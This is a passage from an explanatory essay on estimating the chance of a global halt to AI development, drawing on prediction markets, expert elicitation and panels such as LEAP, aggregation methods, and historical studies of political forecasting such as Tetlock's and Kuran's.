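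People are likely to disagree about whether a halt has occurred, because governments will probably describe an agreement in vague language. Two powers might announce a "pause on dangerous AI" that exempts military projects, or agree to a ceiling on training runs that no existing company wanted to exceed. The traders who had read the resolution criteria most closely would then profit, whether or not they had foreseen the politics.

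### Bets that nobody can collect

Prediction markets also misprice outcomes that would leave nobody to collect the winnings. On Metaculus, 140 forecasters gave a 2% chance that humans will be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If humans survive, a forecaster who answered 0% will get the best possible score, and if they don't, nobody will be left to keep score. The 2% therefore depends on forecasters answering honestly even though a lower answer would score better.

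The same effect applies to questions about a halt, because many people who want one believe the alternative is catastrophe. Suppose a trader gives a 5% chance to a halt before the deadline, a 10% chance to a catastrophe without one, and 85% to neither. Money is useful only in the first and last cases, so the fair price of a Yes is 5/90 of a dollar, or 5.6 cents. If the trader put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, the fair price would rise to 10 cents, even with the same chance of a halt. Traders who expect catastrophe soon also have less reason to lock up money for years, so the price in long-dated markets may leave out the views of the people most worried about AI.

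## Forecaster judgments and expert elicitation

A market on a global AI halt would attract little money, and its traders would wait years for it to resolve. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for choosing and questioning knowledgeable people, can produce an estimate sooner. It can cover questions that no exchange would list, and participants usually have to explain their estimates, so readers can judge the reasoning too.

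### How an elicitation runs

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an elicitation about whether a project led by the US government will build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the United States builds one by the end of 2035. This event has almost as little precedent as a halt, and it matters for a halt because a government that ran the leading project would decide when training stopped. Harms, the MIRI researcher, expects frightened governments to start such projects instead of banning AI.

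The organisers listed 82 candidates, scored them on their knowledge of the US government, their knowledge of AI and their forecasting record, and invited 26. Eleven accepted, six of them professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy. The organisers wanted both groups because forecasters tend to predict better over a year or so, but seldom know how the Pentagon or the Department of Energy works. They also thought that having more than about 12 people would add little accuracy.

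The organisers then wrote the question and sent drafts to other researchers for criticism. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop building the model and also acquired the finished system. A president's unused power to stop a company's training run would not be enough. The organisers also split the event into five non-overlapping forms, such as a consortium of laboratories or a single private contractor, and asked for a probability of each. This let them check whether the five numbers added up to the overall estimate. The sum matched exactly for seven of the 11 participants, was one point off for three, and was eight points off for one.

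The workshop took three hours online. After some training in calibration, each participant privately entered a first estimate with reasons. Everyone then saw the other estimates under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 past American technologies in five reference classes. The government had led 23% of the projects in the class of earlier AI systems and 78% in the class of very expensive projects. After a facilitated discussion, the participants entered their final estimates, which averaged 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy specialists 40%.

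This procedure is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the older Delphi method that does not require the group to agree on a number. Participants first estimate privately because people who have just heard a former intelligence official say 5% will hesitate to say 50%. Each participant also gave a 90% interval for what an ideal superforecaster with all the available information would say. A superforecaster is someone with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually a generalist. The intervals averaged 11% to 61%, so these participants thought better-informed people could reasonably give almost any estimate except one near certainty.

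### Turning many numbers into one

Suppose three people put the chance of a halt at 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is the middle answer, 10%. With an even number of people, it is the midpoint of the two middle answers. The average is the sum of the answers divided by three, or about 20%.

The third common rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result o back into a probability, o/(1 + o). Here the odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their product is 1/891, and its cube root is 0.104, so the combined probability is 0.104/1.104, or 9.4%.

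| Three answers | Median | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 10% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 10% | 34% | 18% |

*One panel of three, and what happens when its lowest or highest member becomes more extreme.*

If the sceptic's estimate drops from 1% to 0.01%, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls by three-quarters. If anyone on the panel answered 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the others thought. Neither change affects the median, so it is protected from extreme answers by poorly informed panelists, but it also leaves out what a single well-informed outlier knows.

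The best rule for combining a panel's forecasts depends on why its members disagree. If one of the three has the right view of world politics and nobody can tell which, the average is correct, because each view has a one-third chance of being true. The geometric mean makes more sense if each answer is a noisy estimate from the same evidence, because errors that multiply the odds in opposite directions cancel.

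The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a warning shot occurs that is four times as likely in futures with a halt as in futures without one. Everyone should multiply their odds by four, so the three answers become 4%, 31% and 80%. The geometric mean is now 29%, whether the answers are updated before or after they are combined. The average is 38% if the three people update before averaging and 51% if the original average is updated. However, the averages for the parts add up to the average for the whole, which isn't generally true of the other two rules. In the workshop on government projects, the averages for the five forms were 14%, 9%, 4%, 4% and 3%, which sum to the overall 34%. The sum of five medians would usually differ from the overall median.

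Three experts' answers could be reported as a 20% or a 9% chance of a halt, depending on the rule used to combine them. Organisers who publish the individual answers let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

### The 2023 workshop on AI policy

In spring 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the institute and Metaculus held a two-day workshop on AI policy with about 20 participants. The organisers described four possible worlds in 2030, asked specialists which developments would lead to each, and turned the most important developments into forecasting questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster then answered them. Each question received five or six forecasts on average, and Metaculus published the medians with a warning not to treat them as authoritative.

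One of the four worlds was a lasting halt. In the participants' story, terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then leads a push for a treaty against training runs above 10^28 FLOP, and China joins because its access to AI chips depends on joining. That ceiling is 10,000 times higher than the one in the MIRI draft. Metaculus published no probability for this world, only for smaller events that might lead towards or away from it.

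| Event | Deadline | Median forecast | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computation for training | 2025 | 10%, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe came first | Did not happen |
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Happened in October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
| Joint statement by three of the largest laboratories committing to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% | Disputable, after the four biggest endorsed a slower pace in September |
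| US limits on computing capacity | 2027 | 15% | None, with weeks left |
| Compulsory chip firmware that tracks use | 2028 | 7% | Open |
| US–China treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% | Open |

*Forecasts from the 2023 workshop.*

The participants were most clearly surprised by compulsory reporting. Less than six months after the workshop, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. One surprise does not prove bad forecasting, but this one shows how fast an American president can act without Congress. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, which shows that a halt imposed by executive order may not last.

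People concerned with a halt are most likely to quote the conditional forecast, because it seems to show that a warning shot triples the chance of strict regulation. Part of that increase comes from how "moderate catastrophe" was defined. It meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The condition therefore already included political attention, which would be expected to make regulation more likely. The participants thought this bar was low, giving an 80% chance that an event would meet it by 2030.

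The participants' estimates are also hard to reconcile. If such catastrophes were equally likely to strike at any time, an 80% chance by the start of 2030 would mean about a 58% chance by the start of 2027. If limits then followed 30% of the time, this route alone would give a 17% chance of limits by 2027, which is more than the 15% that participants gave to limits by any route. This doesn't mean that anyone reasoned badly, since different small groups answered different questions and no one had to make the answers consistent.

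### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) avoids some of these problems. Since June 2025, it has collected monthly forecasts from 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Panelists give numbers and written reasons, and the institute reports the median for each group.

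Not everyone answers every survey. The second wave drew 277 of the experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI for Science* (2025). Still, an 82% response rate is high for busy specialists, and the institute can ask the same people the same question later. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity is an eight. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.2 points in nine months and the superforecasters' by 0.4, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Newcomers may have caused the change on Metaculus' treaty question, but they can't have caused this one because the same people were compared.

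In LEAP's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

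A constant chance of 17% a year, counted to the start of each year named, would produce almost exactly these three numbers. The median expert apparently did not expect the outcome to depend on a particular moment, such as an election or a new generation of models, though individual experts did have such moments in mind. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level. They named the enforcement powers that the European Union would gain in August 2026 as the earliest likely trigger. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less reason to step in if companies restrain themselves, and that governments normally regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

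### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The survey closed the next day. On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the directive did not count, because the question was about a model's initial release and both models were already out.

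The directive gives some support to each side of the panel. The median expert had not expected the probability of a restriction to reach 50% until 2030, and the government intervened within days. But it acted after the model was published, as the experts who expected a late restriction had said governments do.

The directive is decent evidence that Washington has a legal tool for restricting a leading American model and will use it at short notice, so a panelist could reasonably have raised their forecast for 2028. It is weaker evidence that Washington wants AI to slow down, because a government trying to win a race would also deny a model to foreigners while letting Americans keep it. Even if the order had come before 9 June, a judge would have had to decide whether it rested on "safety grounds".

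The ruling hardly matters for a global AI halt. A halt does not require a release restriction, so the 50% for 2030 is not an upper limit on its chance. The British government or the European Union could also make the answer Yes without the United States, but neither could stop AI development alone.

Later government actions gave little support to the experts who expected an early restriction. In June, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* also describes the American approach as voluntary and focused on adoption, and notes that the European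 Union was postponing parts of its AI law. However, early access would let officials see a dangerous model in time to block it, which they could not easily do in June.

The same wave also provides estimates for the first step of a forecast that starts with a warning shot. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event occurs, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, which implies overall chances of roughly 16% and 31%. The 2023 workshop's estimate was far higher, at 80% by 2030, mostly because worrying a minister is enough to meet its definition but not this one. A forecaster who takes the chance of a warning shot from one source and the chance of a halt after a warning shot from another can easily be wrong by a factor of five if the sources define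 the term differently.

Some panelists gave low probabilities to a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules first. Their estimates therefore already account for such restraint, and lowering them further for a possible halt counts the halt twice.

### Estimates that individuals have published

Researchers and bloggers have also published numbers of their own, without a panel.

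| Who | Event | Condition or deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI Futures Project, 2026 | An agreement like their Plan A: a verified slowdown by the US, China and others | Early enough to delay superintelligence to 2040 | 5–20% |
| Guest, 2023 | Serious US–China negotiations on CHARTS, which would prohibit dangerous training runs | Assumes risk awareness moments and a hard push by advocates; no fixed date | About 40% |
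| Barnett, 2023 | Legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years | No fixed date | 10–50% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | People shut down dangerous AI systems and ban them worldwide until researchers solve alignment | Assumes researchers have built such systems and failed to align them | 60% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Nobody ever builds superintelligence, partly because governments might ban it | No deadline | 10% |

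*Published estimates of events related to a global AI halt.*

None of the five figures is the probability of a global AI halt by a stated date, and their average would not be the probability of any particular event. The first comes closest, though it is mainly about a slowdown. If the agreement had a 50% chance of lasting until the pause planned for the mid-2030s, the 5–20% estimate would imply a 2.5–10% chance of a halt.

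The people who proposed the AI Futures Project's plan do not expect it to happen, which critics of the project's figure sometimes miss. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the best course even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of advice for a responsible AI company in a world where governments have made no such deal. Greenblatt calls this world Plan C, and in it the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. His Plan B, in which the US government secures a lead of one to three years, lies between Plan C and international cooperation. Someone who gives "a slowdown" a 20% chance may well be thinking of Plan B, which China would not have to join.

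A donor or bettor has to turn a range such as 5–20% into a single number to act on. The midpoint of that range is 12.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds at its two ends gives 10%. For Barnett's wider range, the same methods give 30% and 25%.

Some surveys mention treaties without measuring how likely respondents think they are. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, by Brandt and Segal, describes a poll of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. According to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 43% of them said that a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. This is an opinion about a treaty's effects, and someone could hold it whether they thought a treaty had a 1% or a 60% chance of happening.

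### Small panels and shared opinions

The median of five people's forecasts is a single person's answer. The workshop's 8.5% probability that an American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025 looks like the midpoint between two people's answers, perhaps 7% and 10%.

The uncertainty from using a small panel depends on how widely experts' opinions vary. Suppose the experts who might be invited have a median forecast of 10%, about two-thirds of them give forecasts between 2% and 33%, and their log odds follow a bell curve. Nine out of ten panels of five would then have a median between about 3% and 29%. For panels of 300, the range would be about 9% to 12%. A 16% forecast from five or six people is therefore compatible with a typical forecast of 5% or 35% across the profession.

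More people reduce this kind of error only as far as their mistakes are independent. If each panelist's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n answers is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 11 forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 3.7 independent ones, and averaging 300 is equivalent to averaging about 4.9. People who follow AI policy read many of the same newsletters, so 0.2 is not a pessimistic guess. This supports the organisers' decision to stop at 11, though a larger panel better shows how widely opinions differ.

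Who takes part may matter more than how many do. Fifteen of the 26 people invited to the workshop on government projects did not attend. Their views are unknown, but if they would have averaged 20% instead of the attendees' 34%, the average for all 26 would have been 26%. The organisers also found candidates partly through their own networks, which tends to favour people who already find the question sensible. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), computer scientists dominate forecasting about advanced AI, and the field should bring in economists and organisational researchers. LEAP largely does this, but even its policy experts come mostly from American think tanks and research groups. A global halt needs Beijing's consent, and a panel with few people who know how Chinese leaders make decisions can only guess whether China would agree.

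The same bias affects individual estimates more strongly, because people who write about the chance of a halt mostly want one, fear one or are arguing with someone who does. A diplomat who considers the idea absurd has no reason to publish an estimate of 0.5%.

Panelists' forecasts of a halt also depend on how fast they expect AI to progress. The median LEAP expert thinks there is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and gives 2050 as the median year if that happens. That is about two decades after Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research, and a gap that large can affect forecasts of a halt more than any disagreement about politics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters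 had underestimated it more. A question about a halt should therefore ask for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress, as LEAP did in its questions on catastrophe.

### Anchors

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number one sees or thinks of. In an elicitation, that number can come from the organisers' data, other participants or a person's own first guess.

Eight of the 11 participants in the workshop on government projects raised their estimates and gave the reference-class data as a reason. The organisers' tool for combining the five classes gave 59% with equal weights, well above most participants' initial estimates. Participants also saw each other's estimates at the same stage as the data, so it is difficult to separate the two influences. Good forecasters should move towards relevant data, but a workshop on a global halt would probably produce higher estimates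 if it opened with the Montreal Protocol and the pandemic than if it opened with the Baruch Plan.

The participants' final estimates stayed close to their initial ones. The organisers report that the changes were fairly small on average, and that the typical 90% interval was about 50 points wide both at the beginning and at the end. The initial estimates also predicted the final ones well, with an R² of 0.9, but this alone doesn't show that the estimates changed little, because R² would be 1 if all 11 participants had added ten points. The three hours of discussion can't show whether participants had already considered most of what the others told them or were anchored to their own first answers.

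Recent news can anchor a whole panel's forecasts. LEAP's experts answered the question about release restrictions soon after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, and many cited that decision. The survey closed on 10 June. If it had opened on 13 June, the directive would have been foremost in their minds, and their forecasts would probably have been higher.

### What the panel was asked

One LEAP question led to a public dispute. The institute gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

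Critics objected in November 2025 that this was wrong in two ways. First, the world could fall well short of the rapid description and still resemble it more than the other two, so the number was too high for the scenario as written. Second, the survey asked for a predicted share of votes, which is different from a probability. A panelist who believes there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will would answer 23%. A panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it would give the same answer, despite seeing no chance of a majority for "rapid". The blogger titotal published a full analysis of the mistake, and the institute changed the wording of its report.

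The institute avoided the second problem in its later question on artificial general intelligence by asking panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree that it exists. A question on a halt could take the same form, such as the probability that most panelists will agree at the end of 2035 that a global AI halt is in force. The organisers would then not have to anticipate every vague statement that the United States and China might issue. But panelists would be forecasting each other's opinions as well as events, and those who want a halt might be slower to accept that a weak one counts.

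A second complaint was that a summary had left out a caveat. In February 2026 the institute wrote that superforecasters were the most "bullish" group about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating them on a benchmark called ForecastBench was 2028, against 2030 for experts. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many superforecasters had also said the milestone would not mean much, since the benchmark contains many data-heavy questions and lets AI systems try repeatedly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the matter, but the full LEAP report did contain the caveat. A headline could similarly report that a panelist gave a "US–China AI treaty" a 40% chance and omit the panelist's explanation that it would be toothless.

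AI matched the superforecasters in July 2026, earlier than the superforecasters had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel made up entirely of AI models, described in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Four leading models estimate the risk of various catastrophes, and the institute publishes their unweighted median. On 10 September, their estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, compared with 2% from LEAP's experts. The institute has also begun to collect the models' forecasts under different policy scenarios.

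Such a panel can answer hundreds of questions, and can answer them again whenever the news changes. It could estimate the chance of a halt for every combination of members, duration and deadline, which would remove much of the confusion over definitions. However, the models have probably learned from much of the same text, so their errors may be strongly correlated, and four models may be little more informative than one. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with excellent records of forecasting AI capabilities have done worse on politics, and that methods for forecasting technical progress often fail in politics. A question about whether governments would halt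 AI after a warning shot is both conditional and political.

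## How well forecasters have foreseen unprecedented political change

Relying on forecasters for the probability of a global AI halt means trusting them to foresee an unprecedented political event. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent about four decades testing how well people forecast politics. In the 1980s he began asking professional political analysts, eventually 284 of them, to estimate the chances of events such as a leader losing office or a government changing its policy within one, three or five years. The questions covered countries both inside and outside their expertise. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

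Even within their own fields, the experts struggled to beat experts from other fields, or a rule which assumed that leaders would fall and policies would change as often as before. Everyone was less accurate about more distant events. The Long Now Foundation sums up the book's message as pundits being no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, deny that the experts did no better than chance. They add that the book had no data on forecasts beyond five years, so it couldn't show that those were futile.

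### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Alongside the main study, Tetlock asked small groups for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Brazil, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list. They also judged 40 cases in which secession, war or negotiation might move a border. The last deadlines passed in 2022.

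Tetlock and colleagues left out countries like Iceland because it is easy to predict that they won't build nuclear weapons. Change was rare even among the plausible candidates. India and Pakistan tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Nine of the 40 border cases ended in a change, including Sudan's split and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

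| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

*Average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns give the score of someone who assigned every case the frequency that later proved correct, which nobody could have known at the time.*

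Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast more accurately than the generalists, who were highly educated people from other fields. In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later.

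A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures the same skill by how well the forecasts rank countries. For a randomly chosen pair of countries, one that went nuclear and one that didn't, specialists' 25-year forecasts had a 97% chance of giving the higher probability to the one that did, compared with 89% for generalists' forecasts.

Specialists in secession and border disputes had no such advantage over generalists. In 25-year forecasts, they gave the border changes that happened an average probability of 37%, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Both groups expected too little change. Border changes that either group thought less than 50% likely happened about one time in ten, compared with one in fifty for the nuclear specialists' forecasts.

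Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the subjects themselves. Building a bomb requires nuclear engineering, which is well understood, and a forecaster can get far by asking whether a state has a weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. No comparable body of knowledge exists for secession. A halt seems closer to a border change in this respect, because the United States and China could agree to one without years of visible preparation, though verifying it would require some.

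The study is small, and its most impressive result depends on three countries. The nuclear specialists still led when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb, or as if an arms race had spread across the Middle East. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of all their answers were zero. This seriously limits the study's relevance to a halt, because people mostly argue over whether its chance is 1%, 5% or 10%, and the scale could barely distinguish these. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the period was calm.

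### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. The participants answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about human extinction by 2100, and had an incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

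By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of all the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation.

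Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The questions covered three standard tests of language models and the date when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
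| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

*Probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred.*

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general scepticism about technology doesn't explain these misses. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million.

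Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to many of the questions concerning unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The resolved questions dealt with AI, energy, carbon capture and weapons, so the tournament has hardly tested how well anyone foresees unprecedented political change. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

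### Twenty-five nuclear powers, and one fewer superpower

Famous forecasts made outside any study have been wrong in both directions. On 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he said there might be as many as 25, as Gard (2012) recounts in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. China became the fifth in 1964, India tested a device in 1974, and Israel had weapons it didn't acknowledge, so there were at most seven nuclear powers in 1975, and there are nine today.

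Kennedy described a feeling and a possibility without giving a probability, which makes the forecast hard to grade. He was also campaigning for a treaty outlawing nuclear tests, which he argued in a speech that year would help the nuclear powers deal with the spread of the weapons (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). A warning can prove wrong because people act on it, but governments never fully adopted the remedy Kennedy wanted. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, and the National Security Archive notes that supporters of a complete ban had considered it important for stopping the spread of the weapons. The NPT followed five years later. Kennedy may have overestimated how many states wanted the bomb, or he may have been right about the danger, and the world may have been lucky in what governments did next.

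Berfrois' *The Greatest of Surprises*, a reprint from *Foreign Policy*, claims that virtually no Western expert or politician, and only one Soviet dissident, foresaw the Soviet collapse. The West German public's expectations were also a poor guide to reunification. Pollsters had been asking West Germans since 1951 whether they expected Germany to reunite in the foreseeable future, and Scheuch (1991) collected the answers in *Survey Results on German Reunification*. Of the years in the table, the share who said "absolutely" or "probably" was highest in 1953, at 43%, and lowest in 1983, at 7%. It was 23% in 1989, when reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union had raised hopes, and Germany reunited in October 1990.

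Reunification is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of a halt, because it needed the consent of four powers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, yet diplomats signed the treaty ten months after the Berlin Wall fell. But the Soviet Union was in deep economic trouble and gave up a position it could hardly afford to hold. Neither the United States nor China is under that kind of pressure to give up AI.

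The Arab uprisings were just as unexpected. On 25 January 2011, with Tunisia's president already in exile and protests starting in Cairo, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the US government considered the Egyptian government stable. President Hosni Mubarak resigned 17 days later.

### Hidden preferences

Participants in these upheavals were often as surprised as the diplomats. Four months after the Berlin Wall fell, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes, but not so quickly, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. People tend to exaggerate what they foresaw, so the true share who expected it may have been lower than 5%.

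The economist Timur Kuran, who drew attention to these figures, had published an explanation of such surprises some months before the Wall fell. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) examines three revolutions that hardly anyone had expected: France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him wouldn't live to see Russia's great explosion. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled Iran, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini kept saying in public that the Shah would fall, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would survive.

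Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, the one they would express in a secret ballot, from the preference they show in public. People choose what to show by weighing each side's rewards and punishments against the discomfort of pretending. A side's rewards grow with its support, so each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do.

Simple functions in place of Kuran's general ones show how this works. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how strongly someone privately wants change, and let S be the share of people they expect to back the opposition openly. Suppose each side's rewards equal its share of support, and the satisfaction of honesty equals the closeness between the person's public and private positions. Backing the government is then worth (1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth S + x. The person joins the opposition when

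S > 1 − x.

Someone with x = 0.9 joins once they expect more than 10% of people to have joined, while someone with x = 0.6 waits for more than 40%. Now suppose that the government adds an extra reward g for loyalty, or an equal punishment for dissent. The condition becomes

S > 1 − x + g/2.

If g is 0.4, everyone's threshold for acting is 20 percentage points higher than before. Even a person who wants change as much as possible won't act until more than 20% of the others have, so nobody goes first and the public looks content. If the government then loses the power or the will to punish people, the thresholds fall by 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind.

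Events in East Germany fit this reasonably well. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, notes that the regime violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people in 1953 and that there were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. In 1989 the Soviet leadership signaled that it wouldn't rescue its allies. Poland's opposition won an election that summer, and protesters in Hungary had pushed their government into negotiations. Stokes, a historian of Eastern Europe, thinks that many outsiders discounted the events in Poland but that East Germans did not. From late September, people in Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays. *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (2019), a German political journal, puts the crowd there at 70,000 on 9 October and the crowd in East Berlin at 500,000 on 4 November, five days before the Wall fell. It also stresses that nobody knew at the time how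 events would turn out.

After a regime falls, people can safely talk about old grievances, and many do. Kuran argues that a writer can then find enough evidence to support almost any theory of why the revolution had to happen. Tetlock made a related complaint at a conference in June 2026, saying that people are often bad at predicting events but very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

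In a competing account to Kuran's, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If Opp is right, many of them marched because they felt powerful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the population considered its government unshakeable. But the people surveyed were recalling their expectations after the protests had succeeded, and may have remembered being more confident than they were.

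In Kuran's model, private anger alone is a poor warning sign, because people may stay quiet however unhappy they are. He cites research on France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and discontent.

### Ten people and one changed mind

Polls can miss a coming political change because people hide their preferences. They can also miss it when everyone answers honestly, as the sociologist Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does.

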